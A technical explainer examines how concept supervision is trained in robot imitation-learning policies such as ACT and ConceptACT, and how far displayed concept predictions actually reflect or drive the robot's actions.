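# Concept bottlenecks in imitation-learning policies: how concept supervision is trained and how far it makes a robot's decisions transparent

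## Imitation learning, concept models and three meanings of transparency

Imitation learning trains a robot on recordings of people doing a task. A person guides the arm through a few dozen attempts while a computer logs camera images, joint positions and commands. A neural network, called the policy, then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. Engineers do not have to define good behaviour, which is hard to do for tasks such as opening a plastic bag or fastening a shoe, but they cannot easily inspect how the resulting network works. Concept supervision is one proposed remedy. Engineers label each recording with properties that a person would name, such as "red" and "cube", and train the network to predict those labels from its internal vectors. Anyone can then see which colour and shape the network predicts while the robot moves.

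*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its present form in image classification. *ConceptACT* (Karalus and Schwenker, 2026) applied a version of it to a robot arm that sorts coloured objects. How transparent such a robot becomes depends on how the policy computes its actions and on which of several meanings of "transparent" is intended.

### Behaviour cloning

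Behaviour cloning is the most direct kind of imitation learning. It treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) puts the typical approach, engineers train a classifier or regressor to predict the expert's action from the observation. Let $D$ be the set of recorded pairs $(s,a)$, where $s$ is what the robot sensed and $a$ is what the demonstrator did. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, then minimises

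$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),a)\big].$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's. For joint angles, it is usually the absolute (L1) or squared (L2) difference. For discrete actions, it is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for classifiers.

This formula does not state the task. A demonstrator who puts red cubes in one tray and yellow ones in another shows the results of a rule without stating it, and the policy may fit those results using colour or anything else that correlated with colour in the recordings.

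The formula also scores the policy only on situations the demonstrator encountered. In use, a small error moves the arm slightly off course, the next image looks less like the training data, and the next error tends to be larger. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates Ross and Bagnell's worst-case bound. If the policy misjudges a deterministic expert's action with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, its shortfall in performance can grow as $\epsilon H^2$. The bound is quadratic in $H$ because an error can occur at any step and can spoil all the steps that remain. With one error in a thousand over 500 steps, the bound allows a loss on the order of 250 steps' worth of performance, compared with half a step if errors did not compound.

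### Action Chunking with Transformers

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which was designed to limit this compounding. To demonstrate a task, an operator moves two small "leader" arms and two larger arms follow, while the system records all joint positions and images from four cameras fifty times a second. An action consists of 14 target joint positions, seven for each arm. ACT predicts the next $k$ actions as a chunk, which divides the number of decisions in a task by $k$. The average success rate on two simulated tasks, each learned once from scripted demonstrations and once from human ones, rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100.

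An image network reduces each camera picture of 480 by 640 pixels to a grid of 15 by 20 cells and represents each cell with 512 numbers. Each cell becomes one token, so a camera supplies 300 tokens and four cameras supply 1,200. One learned linear map turns the joint positions into another token of the same length, and a second map does the same for the style variable, $z$, making 1,202 tokens in total. In each encoder layer, every token computes attention weights over all the tokens and takes in a weighted blend of them. A token that began as a corner of the wrist camera's picture therefore soon also carries information about the joints and the other views. The decoder starts from $k$ position vectors, one for each future time step, applies attention from each vector to the encoder's output, and converts the results into $k$ sets of 14 joint targets.

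The style variable deals with variation between demonstrations. People hand an object from one gripper to the other at a slightly different spot each time, and the camera images do not determine which spot it will be. During training, a separate style network reads the demonstrated chunk together with the joint positions and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws $z$. The decoder can therefore reproduce a particular demonstration without having to guess its style from the images. At run time there is no demonstrated chunk to read. The engineers discard the style network and set $z$ to zero, the centre of the distribution towards which training has pulled it. The full loss is

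$$\mathcal{L}_{ACT}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi}\big[\lVert \hat a_{t:t+k}-a_{t:t+k}\rVert_1\big]+\beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid a_{t:t+k},\bar o_t)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the L1 distance between the predicted chunk $\hat a$ and the demonstrated chunk $a$. The paper's algorithm listing uses a squared error, but in the text Zhao and colleagues specify L1 and report that it models the actions more precisely. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the style network's distribution $q_\phi$, computed from the chunk and the joint positions $\bar o_t$, departs from a standard Gaussian. The weight $\beta$, set to 10, controls how much information the style variable $z$ can carry. Removing $z$ lowered success on the simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2% when the data came from people, but made almost no difference with scripted demonstrations.

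ACT is still a common starting point. *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) uses it as one of two base policies, and Karalus and Schwenker build their policy by replacing ACT's last encoder layer with one that attends to concepts.

### Why the encoder's vectors are unreadable

For a single moment, the encoder of the original ACT outputs 1,202 vectors of 512 numbers, about 615,000 in all. They are hard to interpret because no single number has a dependable meaning. The loss scores only joint targets, so nothing in training favours reserving a coordinate for "red" as long as the arm ends up in the right place. The quantity is not really the obstacle, since one colour image from ACT's cameras holds more numbers and people read images without effort.

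Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute the problem to superposition: a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over several coordinates. They studied vision-language-action policies, which are much larger than ACT and take a written instruction as well as images. In one of these policies, they found that no individual coordinate kept a nameable meaning on unseen runs. Some directions that combine many coordinates did, after a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions) had separated them. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a robot can complete its task without any general understanding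 of it, so the policy may not contain a clean concept for an autoencoder to find.

A machine may be able to recover information from a network that a person cannot read. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier fitted to the internal vectors of a finished network to see whether they determine some property. Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary bird classifier for attributes such as wing colour and got an average error of about 9%. A network they trained on the attributes from the start had an error of about 3%. The gap is a reason to include concepts in training, at least where someone knows in advance which ones matter.

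### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, maps the input $x$ to predicted concepts $\hat c = g(x)$, and the second, $f$, maps those concepts to the output $\hat y = f(g(x))$. Koh and colleagues studied two applications. In one, $g$ estimates ten clinical variables from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and $f$ uses them to grade arthritis. In the other, $g$ predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes of a photographed bird, and $f$ uses them to identify which of 200 species it is. Only training requires concept labels $c$. A user can also intervene by correcting a predicted concept. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value, and $f$ then computes a new grade.

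There are three ways to train the two parts.

- *Independent* training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concepts. In use, $f$ receives the predictions of $g$, errors included, although it learned from clean values.
- *Sequential* training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the predictions of $g$, so that $f$ can adapt to their typical errors.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising, over the training examples, $L_Y(f(g(x)),y)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x),c_j)$, where $L_Y$ is the task loss and $L_{C_j}$ the loss for concept $j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of a concept error. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and as it grows the result approaches sequential training.

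On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and a standard network with no concept training 17.5%. Joint training closes most of the gap because it lets the task loss reshape the concepts, but the concepts can then drift from their intended meanings. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 in the x-ray model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate, because $f$ had learned to rely on values that no longer matched the units' clinical names.

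The concepts that $g$ passes to $f$ can be soft or hard, in the terms of *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). A soft concept is a number between 0 and 1, say 0.7 for "red". A hard concept is the same number thresholded at 0.5, so here $f$ receives only "yes". The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 may encode something other than redness, an effect known as leakage. Hard concepts prevent this, with some loss of accuracy. The bird classifiers with sequential or joint training passed on even softer values, the logits (unnormalised scores) from which the probabilities are computed. A logit has no natural value for "definitely red", so Koh and colleagues intervened by setting it to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead had a higher error rate (22.4% against 19.9%) but responded better to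 corrections.

All these designs assume that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the output. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this as $y \perp x \mid c$ in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred such models. If the concept list is incomplete, the missing information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the concept values. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal with images alone, mostly in classification, where a list of attributes has a fair chance of being complete, but a complete list is harder to draw up for a moving robot arm.

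### Three claims about one red cube

In Karalus and Schwenker's sorting task, red cubes, green cubes and blue cylinders belong in Area A and everything else belongs in Area B, according to the equation in their appendix. The prose beneath the equation describes a somewhat different rule, but under both, a red cube belongs in A and a yellow cube in B. A red cube lies on the table, a screen beside the robot shows "colour: red, shape: cube", and the arm puts the cube in Area A. Someone who calls this robot transparent could be making any of three claims.

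**A person can read the concept from the network.** This is a claim about accuracy, and anyone can check it by comparing the concept on the screen with what is on the table over many new scenes. If the policy is plain ACT with a concept head, a small classifier that takes the encoder's output, the screen may be right every time. But if someone changes "red" to "yellow" by hand, the cube still goes to Area A, because no connection runs from the head to the arm. Koh and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that predict concepts as a side task, where editing the concept doesn't change the output.

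This robot still responds to colour. If a real yellow cube is on the table, a competent policy takes it to Area B. The cube's colour affects the action through some route in the encoder that bypasses the prediction on the screen, which has no effect on what the robot does.

Real policies show a similar gap between what a probe can recover and what drives behaviour. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined five vision-language-action policies and could easily decode the written instruction from their internal vectors. Yet OpenVLA-OFT, one of the five, still completed 96% of one group of simulated tasks when given an empty instruction, against 99.2% with the proper text. In another group, where the same scene allows several goals, success fell from 98.8% to 12%. Finding the instruction in the vectors with a probe therefore does not show which tasks depend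 on it.

**The action depends on the concept.** Testing this means changing the predicted concept while holding everything else fixed, and observing how the arm moves. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish this test from naming an internal feature, which records that the feature is active when some fact holds. Only forcing the feature to a high value shows whether the policy acts through it. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA, forcing a single named feature raised the share of steps in which the arm's movement matched the name from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92.

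Suppose engineers rewire the sorting robot so that its colour prediction feeds the decoder, and overwriting "red" with "yellow" now sends the cube to Area B. The second claim then holds, because the prediction influences the arm. But the decoder also receives the image tokens, and through them the policy may have learned other patterns from the demonstrations, for instance that objects from the far edge of the table usually went to B. If a red cube at the far edge then goes to B while the screen still shows "red, cube", the prediction doesn't explain the action. Any such route around the concepts is a bypass path. Koh and colleagues warn that a bypass path also complicates interventions, since it may carry its own version of the concept that the user has just edited. The policy of Karalus and Schwenker has a bypass path by design, because it joins the original tokens to the output of the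 concept layer, and they acknowledge that the decoder could in theory make no use of the concepts.

**The concepts account for the whole decision.** This third claim requires a strict bottleneck, in which the action depends only on the predicted concepts. For a robot arm, the claim is plausible for the choice between Area A and Area B, which follows from colour and shape, but much less so for the path of the gripper. Two red cubes at the same pickup spot, one turned by thirty degrees, share every concept value but need different joint targets, which breaks the assumption that Knab and colleagues state. In the fine manipulation tasks for which Zhao and colleagues built ACT, an error of millimetres means failure. Engineers could add concepts for position and angle until the list determined the movement, but the screen would then show something close to a full geometric description of the scene.

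A strict bottleneck does not guarantee that its labels are accurate either. The x-ray model with the low $\lambda$ sent every prediction through its ten named values, yet the names described those values poorly. A sorting robot could likewise base its entire choice on a unit labeled "red" that actually tracks the cube's position.

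## Where the concept prediction sits in the policy

Some of these claims can be ruled out from the policy's architecture alone, without running the robot. We can identify them by tracing every route the image of the red cube can take from the camera to the motors. In the table, $h$ stands for the encoder's vectors, $\hat c$ for the predicted concepts and $a$ for the joint targets.

| Placement | What the network computes | Routes from camera to arm |
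|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | $\hat c=g(h)$, then $a=f(\hat c)$ | One, through the concepts |
| Concept head | $a=f(h)$ and, separately, $\hat c=g(h)$ | One, past the concepts |
| Concept-attention layer, as in ConceptACT | $\hat c=g(h)$, then $a=f(h,\hat c)$ | Two: one through the concepts, one past them |

In a strict bottleneck, all the information that guides the arm, including a cube's position, has to pass through the concepts. A concept head sits on a side branch and can affect the arm only during training. When the head predicts the wrong colour, for example, the correction passes back through it into the encoder and adjusts weights that the arm also depends on.

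A concept-attention layer computes how strongly each token attends to concepts such as "red" and "green". The layer averages these weights for display and also uses them to blend concept vectors, which it passes on towards the decoder. Karalus and Schwenker chose differently from the layer's inventors on whether to pass anything else along with the blend.

### The Concept Transformer

In *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) designed the layer to replace the last stage of an image classifier, which turns internal vectors into class scores. An ordinary attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares each query with all the keys, converts the comparisons into weights, and averages the values using those weights. In the Concept Transformer, only the queries come from the image. The keys and values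 come from $C$ learned vectors, one for each concept, which stay the same for every image after training.

If the image has $P$ patches and each vector has $d$ numbers, the weights form a table with one row per patch and one column per concept:

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\in\mathbb{R}^{P\times C}.$$

Each row sums to one. The layer multiplies $A$ by the values $V$ (of shape $C\times d$) and by an output matrix $O$ (of shape $d\times n$, for $n$ classes), then averages over the patches. Every step after the softmax is linear, so averaging the weights first gives the same result:

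$$\text{score}_i(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\gamma_c(x)\,\beta_{c,i},\qquad \gamma_c(x)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\alpha_{pc},\qquad \beta_{c,i}=(VO)_{ci}.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ are fixed after training. The image affects the scores only through the $C$ numbers $\gamma_c$, so this design is a strict bottleneck followed by a logistic regression.

Rigotti and colleagues give a simple example with the ten digits as concepts and "even" and "odd" as classes. Their network classified one handwritten 8 as odd because the concept "9" received more attention than the concept "8". With invented numbers, if "9" has an attention weight of 0.6 and favours "odd" by 4 points, and "8" has a weight of 0.4 and favours "even" by 4 points, then "odd" leads by 0.8 and has a probability of 69%. Setting the weight of "9" to zero puts "even" ahead by 1.6 and lowers the probability of "odd" to 17%.

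Rigotti and colleagues call such explanations faithful by design, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the decision. Their Proposition 1 says that if $i_c$ is the class that concept $c$ favours most, setting $\gamma_c$ to zero must lower the probability of $i_c$. The proof is short. The odds of $i_c$ against any other class $k$ are

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{c'}\gamma_{c'}\,(\beta_{c',i_c}-\beta_{c',k})\Big).$$

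Setting $\gamma_c$ to zero removes the term $\gamma_c(\beta_{c,i_c}-\beta_{c,k})$, which is positive for every $k \neq i_c$ because $\beta_{c,i}$ is largest at $i=i_c$. This lowers the odds of $i_c$ against every alternative, and therefore its probability.

The paper also concludes that $\gamma_c$ and the probability of $i_c$ are positively correlated, but the proof does not establish this. The proof changes one weight and holds the others fixed, but in a running network the weights sum to one, so one can rise only if others fall. Suppose "red wing" favours the class "cardinal" by 5 points and "red beak" favours it by 1. With attention split evenly, "cardinal" leads by 3. If the weight on "red beak" rises to 0.8 and the weight on "red wing" falls to 0.2, the lead shrinks to 1.8, even though "red beak" also favours "cardinal".

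The displayed weights also differ from those in the theorem, whose derivation assumes a single set of attention weights. The experiments run several sets in parallel, each with its own slice of the value vectors. The published code averages these sets before returning them, so a person sees one weight per concept even though the class score depends on several.

Proposition 1 does not use concept labels, so it also holds for concept vectors that nobody has named. Rigotti and colleagues treat the match with human concepts as a separate property, plausibility, and obtain it by supervising the weights. On photographs of everyday objects, their network was 61.2% accurate both with no concept supervision and with the strongest supervision they tried, but the mean squared error of its concepts fell from 0.246 to 0.060. Both networks satisfy the proposition, but someone would learn very little from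 reading concepts such as "wheel" or "furry" from the unsupervised one.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Rigotti and colleagues insisted on linearity because of an argument among language researchers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined text classifiers in which a recurrent network processes the words in both directions and an attention layer then takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and took the brightest words to be responsible for the answer. In one negative film review, the bright word was "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed different weights, centred on "was", that gave the same output with the rest of the network unchanged. Even randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

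They also compared the weights with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a given word changed. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two averaged about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word on its own before averaging. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes the words before the attention layer sees them. The vector at "waste" already contains information from much of the sentence, so a weight on that vector does not apply to that word alone.

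Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights can't be replaced independently of the rest of the network, because the network learns them together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had looked for alternative weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding a second possible explanation doesn't refute the first, since people use attention as one possible explanation rather than the only one.

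Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests gave mixed results. With all weights forced to be equal, a classifier of news articles scored 0.960 instead of 0.964 (on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect). Attention cannot explain much in that task, because the classifier does almost as well without learned weights. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to match the original's predictions with weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those of Jain and Wallace. To test the new weights, they used them in a simple classifier that processes each word separately. For diabetes it scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the alternatives, but for anaemia the two sets did equally well. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that these networks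 had to copy the original's predictions text by text, including its mistakes, which pushes them towards similar attention.

Similar doubts persist for current language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model instructed not to produce a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to produce the word, its attention to the word's mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it produced the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

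The Concept Transformer avoids Jain and Wallace's objection because no further nonlinear network stands between its attention weights and its answer. Attending to concepts instead of words would not be enough without this. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) claims faithfulness on the same grounds, citing the same proposition. *FaCT* (2025), another image classifier, has the additive property without this kind of attention, since each class score is a sum of contributions from concept activations only.

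Concept supervision weakens Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence. An ordinary network learns its attention weights to improve its output, which gives at least some reason to read them as part of how the output came about. With concept labels, a layer can put all its weight on "red" because doing so lowers the concept loss, even if the rest of the network doesn't use "red". An accurate read-out is therefore even weaker evidence that the network uses a concept here than in the text classifiers.

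### ConceptACT's layer, step by step

Karalus and Schwenker moved the concept-attention layer from the end of an image classifier to the middle of a robot policy, ACT. They chose the last layer of ACT's encoder, which receives the images, the joint state and the style variable, because they expect the most abstract representation there. The other two candidates were the style network, which receives only joint positions and actions and so cannot learn colours, and the action decoder, which generates movements and usually has a single layer.

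That expectation is reasonable for colour and shape but less so for geometry. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that when vision-language-action policies were probed, the signals most important for action often peaked well before the final visual representation. A concept such as "gripper touching the rim" might therefore be easier to predict from an earlier layer.

They describe keeping three ordinary encoder layers and replacing the fourth with the concept layer. The robot has one camera on the gripper and one overhead. If each supplies the same 15 by 20 grid as in the original ACT, $S=602$ tokens enter the concept layer as a matrix $X$ of shape $602\times512$. For the concept class "colour", the layer then does the following.

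1. It takes four learned vectors, for red, green, blue and yellow, stored as a matrix $E$ of shape $4\times512$.
2. It computes queries $Q=XW_Q$ of shape $602\times512$ from the tokens, and keys $K=EW_K$ and values $V=EW_V$, each of shape $4\times512$, from the colour vectors.
3. It applies a softmax to $QK^{\top}/\sqrt{512}$, which gives the attention weights $\alpha$, a table of shape $602\times4$. Every token, including the ones for the joints and the style variable, divides a total weight of one among the four colours.
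4. It multiplies $\alpha$ by $V$. The result, of shape $602\times512$, gives each token its own blend of the four colour values.

Shape has three learned vectors and its own set of matrices, and the sorting task has a third concept class, also with its own set. The original Concept Transformer puts all concepts into one softmax, so more attention to "red" leaves less for "cube". Karalus and Schwenker give each class a separate softmax, so more attention to "red" leaves less only for the other colours. To read out the concepts, they average each class's weights over the 602 tokens, and the concept loss compares that average with the demonstrator's label.

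For each token, the layer now has the original vector and one blend for each of the three concept classes. It joins these four vectors end to end into 2,048 numbers, and a learned projection reduces them to 512. The decoder receives a matrix $Y$ of shape $602\times512$, the same shape as the output of an ordinary encoder layer, so nothing downstream needs to change. The second task, in which the robot puts three objects in order, has seven concept classes, so the joined vector has 4,096 numbers.

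Each token in this layer attends only to the concept vectors, not to other tokens as in an ordinary encoder layer. The joint-state token can therefore reflect the cube's colour only if that information reached it in the three preceding layers. Those layers also mix each image token with all the others, so a high weight on "red" at one patch doesn't show that the red object is there. The text classifiers have the same mixing problem.

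The published parameter counts do not fit the description of the concept layer as a replacement for an ordinary layer. An ordinary layer of this size has about 4.3 million weights, and the equations for the concept layer with three classes give about 3.4 million, so the swap should shrink the network from 51.6 million parameters to about 50.7 million. Karalus and Schwenker list 56.1 million. That figure better fits a concept layer added on top of four ordinary layers, in which case some of the policy's advantage over plain ACT could come from its extra depth.

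### The bypass path

The projection after the concatenation shows exactly how the original tokens get past the concepts. Its weight matrix consists of one block of 512 columns for the original token and one for each concept class. Writing the blocks separately gives, for token $s$,

$$Y_s=W_0X_s+\sum_{j}W_j\,o_s^{(j)}+b,$$

where $o_s^{(j)}$ is the blend for concept class $j$. If training drives the blocks $W_j$ to zero, the decoder receives $W_0X_s+b$, and the colour prediction has no effect on the arm. The read-out could still be perfect. It depends only on the attention weights, which the layer computes before this step.

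The concept loss does not prevent this. It trains the concept vectors, the query and key matrices, and the layers beneath. The value matrices and the projection do not affect the read-out, so only the action loss trains them. That loss rewards using the concept blends only to the extent that they help reproduce the demonstrator's movements.

The blends also give the decoder no new information. The layer computes $o_s^{(j)}$ from $X_s$ and trained constants, so everything in the blend is already in the token next to it. The concept route can at most present colour in a more convenient form. It also has much less capacity than the original token, which has 512 numbers. The four colour weights sum to one, so they provide only three free numbers per token, and the shape weights provide two.

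Karalus and Schwenker needed a path around the concept layer because colour and shape do not specify where the arm should close the gripper. They present this path as a departure from the original Concept Transformer. "Bottleneck" is a loose name for ConceptACT because information can reach the policy's actions without passing through the concept layer.

Proposition 1 does not carry over to ConceptACT. The proof requires that the input affect the output only through the concept weights, but in ConceptACT the original token also affects the output. The proof also requires a linear step from weights to scores, where ConceptACT has a decoder with attention and nonlinear stages. Finally, the proposition is about the probability of a preferred class. A chunk of joint targets has no preferred class, so the proposition itself would have to be restated before anyone could prove it for a robot arm.

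Deleting the original token from the concatenation would not fully fix this, because ConceptACT averages the concept weights only for the read-out, while its decoder receives the 602 tokens separately. In the Concept Transformer, averaging over patches is part of computing the class scores, so the averaged weights determine the output. Suppose that in one scene every ConceptACT token gives "red" a weight of 0.5, and in another half the tokens give it 1 and the other half 0. The read-out is 0.5 both times, but the decoder receives different vectors. The policy could use that pattern to encode, for instance, the position of the cube.

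The bypass also limits what a test that changes the input can show. Rigotti and colleagues edited a photograph of a cardinal to make the bird blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the predicted species changed to indigo bunting. The new prediction must have come through the attention weights, because their classifier has no other path to the output. The equivalent test on ConceptACT, swapping the red cube for a yellow one, would not show whether the concepts affected the arm's actions, because the policy could get the new colour from the original tokens.

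### ConceptACT-Heads, and what engineers can remove

For comparison, Karalus and Schwenker also built ConceptACT-Heads, which leaves ACT's encoder unchanged and attaches one classifier per concept class to the encoder's first output token. Each classifier has two layers. The first reduces the token's 512 numbers to a smaller hidden vector (128 numbers would match the published parameter counts) and sets negative values to zero. The second produces one logit per concept value. The heads add only about 0.2 million weights in the sorting task.

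Karalus and Schwenker describe the first token as a global summary of the robot's current state, but in their ordering of the tokens, the first one is the style variable $z$. The engineers set $z$ to zero at run time, so this token starts with the same value for every scene and has to pick up the cube's colour from the image tokens as it passes through the encoder. That can work, since many transformers have a summary token that starts out constant.

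During training, however, the token is not constant. The style network computes $z$ from the demonstrated movement, so $z$ may contain information about where the arm is going. A head that learned to use this information to predict the target area, for example, would not have it at deployment. The penalty on $z$ limits how much information it can carry, but Karalus and Schwenker do not report whether the heads rely on $z$.

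Besides the route from the concepts to the action, the two versions differ in whether they predict concepts from a single token or from all of them, and one has several million more weights. Karalus and Schwenker credit the attention mechanism for the concept-attention version's better task performance, but their comparison does not separate its effect from that of the other differences.

They also write that engineers can discard the concept prediction components once training is complete. This is entirely true of ConceptACT-Heads, where an engineer can delete the classifiers without changing the arm's movements. In the concept-attention version, an engineer can remove only the averaging step and the display. The attention weights, the concept vectors and the projection have to stay, because the decoder has learned to work with $Y$. Passing $X$ straight to the decoder would give it a kind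 of vector it never received in training, even if the concept blocks $W_j$ were all zero.

When Karalus and Schwenker say that the deployed policy needs no concepts, they mean that nobody has to supply any. The policy still computes concept weights at every step, and the read-out only takes an average over numbers that already exist. Removing the read-out would therefore save almost no computation, and it would take away the only thing an operator could inspect.

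### Diffusion and vision-language-action policies

ConceptACT is unusual in placing labelled, human-named concepts inside the encoder. Other recent policies share some of these features. *ConceptTree* (2026), for example, has the stated aim of semantic transparency in robotic manipulation. Several others use the extra predictions mainly to improve training, and most of the designs resemble a concept head.

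*HiMaCon* (2025) is the most similar method, because it also modifies ACT. It discovers "manipulation concepts" in unlabelled recordings and then trains a policy to predict them along with the actions. In ACT, a second output on the decoder produces 256 numbers for each time step of the chunk. *HiMaCon* makes a similar change to Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Both policies compute the action and the concept prediction separately from a shared internal vector, so the prediction can improve that vector during training but is not used to choose the movement. The discovered concepts also have no human names, so an operator would learn no more from looking at the 256 numbers than from looking at the encoder.

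In another diffusion policy, *ISS Policy* (2025), the extra predictions come after the action. A small recurrent network takes the proposed actions and the robot's state and estimates how far the gripper will move. A second predictor uses this estimate to predict how the scene will change. Errors in these predictions are used to correct the policy during training, and both predictors are switched off at deployment. The predictions describe geometry and motion rather than named properties. Because they are computed from the proposed action, an operator could use them to see the expected effects of a movement, but not why the robot chose it.

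Vision-language-action policies contain a language model, so they can naturally express concepts in words. *ACTLLM* (2025) trains such a policy to generate both scene descriptions and actions, with a loss that ties the two more closely. People can read the descriptions, but joint training alone does not ensure that the actions depend on them. If the policy computes the action from the same internal vectors as the description, and not from the description itself, then a sentence such as "a red cube is on the left" plays the same role as the output of a concept head.

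Other policies do use an intermediate output to produce the action. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) groups earlier work of this kind by whether the added guidance is linguistic or visual, and proposes guidance in the form of actions, including an explicit draft of the movement. This is closer to ConceptACT's design, since the guidance supplements the camera images rather than replacing them. A person could also inspect and perhaps edit a draft trajectory. It would show where the gripper is about to go, but not that the cube is going to Area A because it is red.

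A policy can also receive its concepts from a person. Karalus and Schwenker compare their method with LAV-ACT, a version of ACT that takes a task description such as "Pick up the red cube and place it into zone A" and uses it to rescale and shift the visual features. An operator can change "red" to "yellow" in the text and watch what the arm does, which is a kind of intervention. But LAV-ACT doesn't predict concepts, so if the description specifies a red cube and the cube on the table is yellow, no output shows which colour the policy has detected.

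## What the concept labels say and how well they can be predicted

ConceptACT shows which colour the policy has detected, but it can only output values that people used to label its demonstrations. Karalus and Schwenker ask the demonstrator to note one value per concept class at the start of each demonstration, for example that the object is red and a cube. The recording provides no other concept supervision.

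### One label for a whole demonstration

Each note becomes a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the position of the correct value and 0s everywhere else. The paper's example is a rough blue cube that belongs in zone B. If the colours are listed as red, green, blue and yellow, its colour label is $(0,0,1,0)$. Its surface label is $(0,1)$, in the order "smooth", "rough", and its zone label is $(0,1,0)$, in the order A, B, C.

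The policy trains on single timesteps, so the program copies these vectors to every timestep of the recording:

$$c_t^{T_j}=c^{(e(t)),T_j}.$$

Here $T_j$ is a concept class and $e(t)$ is the recording that contains timestep $t$. Suppose a demonstrator takes eight seconds to move a red cube from pickup location 3 to Area A. At fifty timesteps a second, the recording has 400 timesteps. The table shows four of them, along with two properties an operator might also want to see.

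| Timestep | What is happening | ConceptACT's label | Grasped? | Above Area A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The gripper approaches the cube | red, cube | no | no |
| 200 | The arm carries the cube | red, cube | yes | no |
| 330 | The arm holds the cube over the area | red, cube | yes | yes |
| 390 | The gripper has let go | red, cube | no | yes |

The last two columns change within the recording, so a single value per episode can't express them. ConceptACT has no label for whether the robot is holding the cube, though someone watching may care more about that than about the cube's colour. The same limit would affect a system such as *ConceptTree*, which selects manipulation skills by applying concept predicates to camera images, because the choice between "grasp" and "release" depends on facts that change as the robot works.

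Karalus and Schwenker describe this as a deliberate trade-off. Labelling every timestep would take far more work and could introduce inconsistencies, whereas people often record in batches anyway, such as ten episodes with red cubes. For tasks in which a concept changes, they recommend several shorter episodes. Cutting the recording above at the grasp and at the release would keep "grasped" constant within each piece, but finding the cuts takes the same work as marking when "grasped" changes.

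A constant label suits colour and shape, which stay the same while the arm moves, but it suits pickup location less well because the policy receives only the current images and joint positions. Once the arm has carried the cube away, the images may no longer show where it was picked up, yet the label is still "location 3". The network must then predict the location from any remaining clues, such as the arm's pose early in the lift. We should therefore expect its accuracy on pickup location to fall during a demonstration, even if training went well.

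### The sorting and ordering tasks

In the sorting task, the robot picks up one object from one of five locations and puts it in Area A or Area B. There are ten kinds of object: cubes in red, green and yellow, rectangular blocks in all four colours, and cylinders in red, green and blue. The equation in the appendix sends an object to Area A if

$$(\text{cube}\wedge\text{colour}\in\{\text{red},\text{green}\})\ \vee\ (\text{cylinder}\wedge\text{blue}),$$

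and to Area B otherwise. The competing rule in the prose sends everything red and every rectangular block that is not yellow to Area A. In the following table, the first letter in each cell is the area according to the equation and the second is the area according to the prose.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | A, A | A, B | none | B, B |
| Rectangular block | B, A | B, A | B, A | B, B |
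| Cylinder | B, A | B, B | A, B | none |

The rules give different results for six of the ten kinds. They give the same result for red cubes and yellow blocks, the two kinds that Karalus and Schwenker kept out of training and used for testing, so the choice of rule does not change which test placements count as correct.

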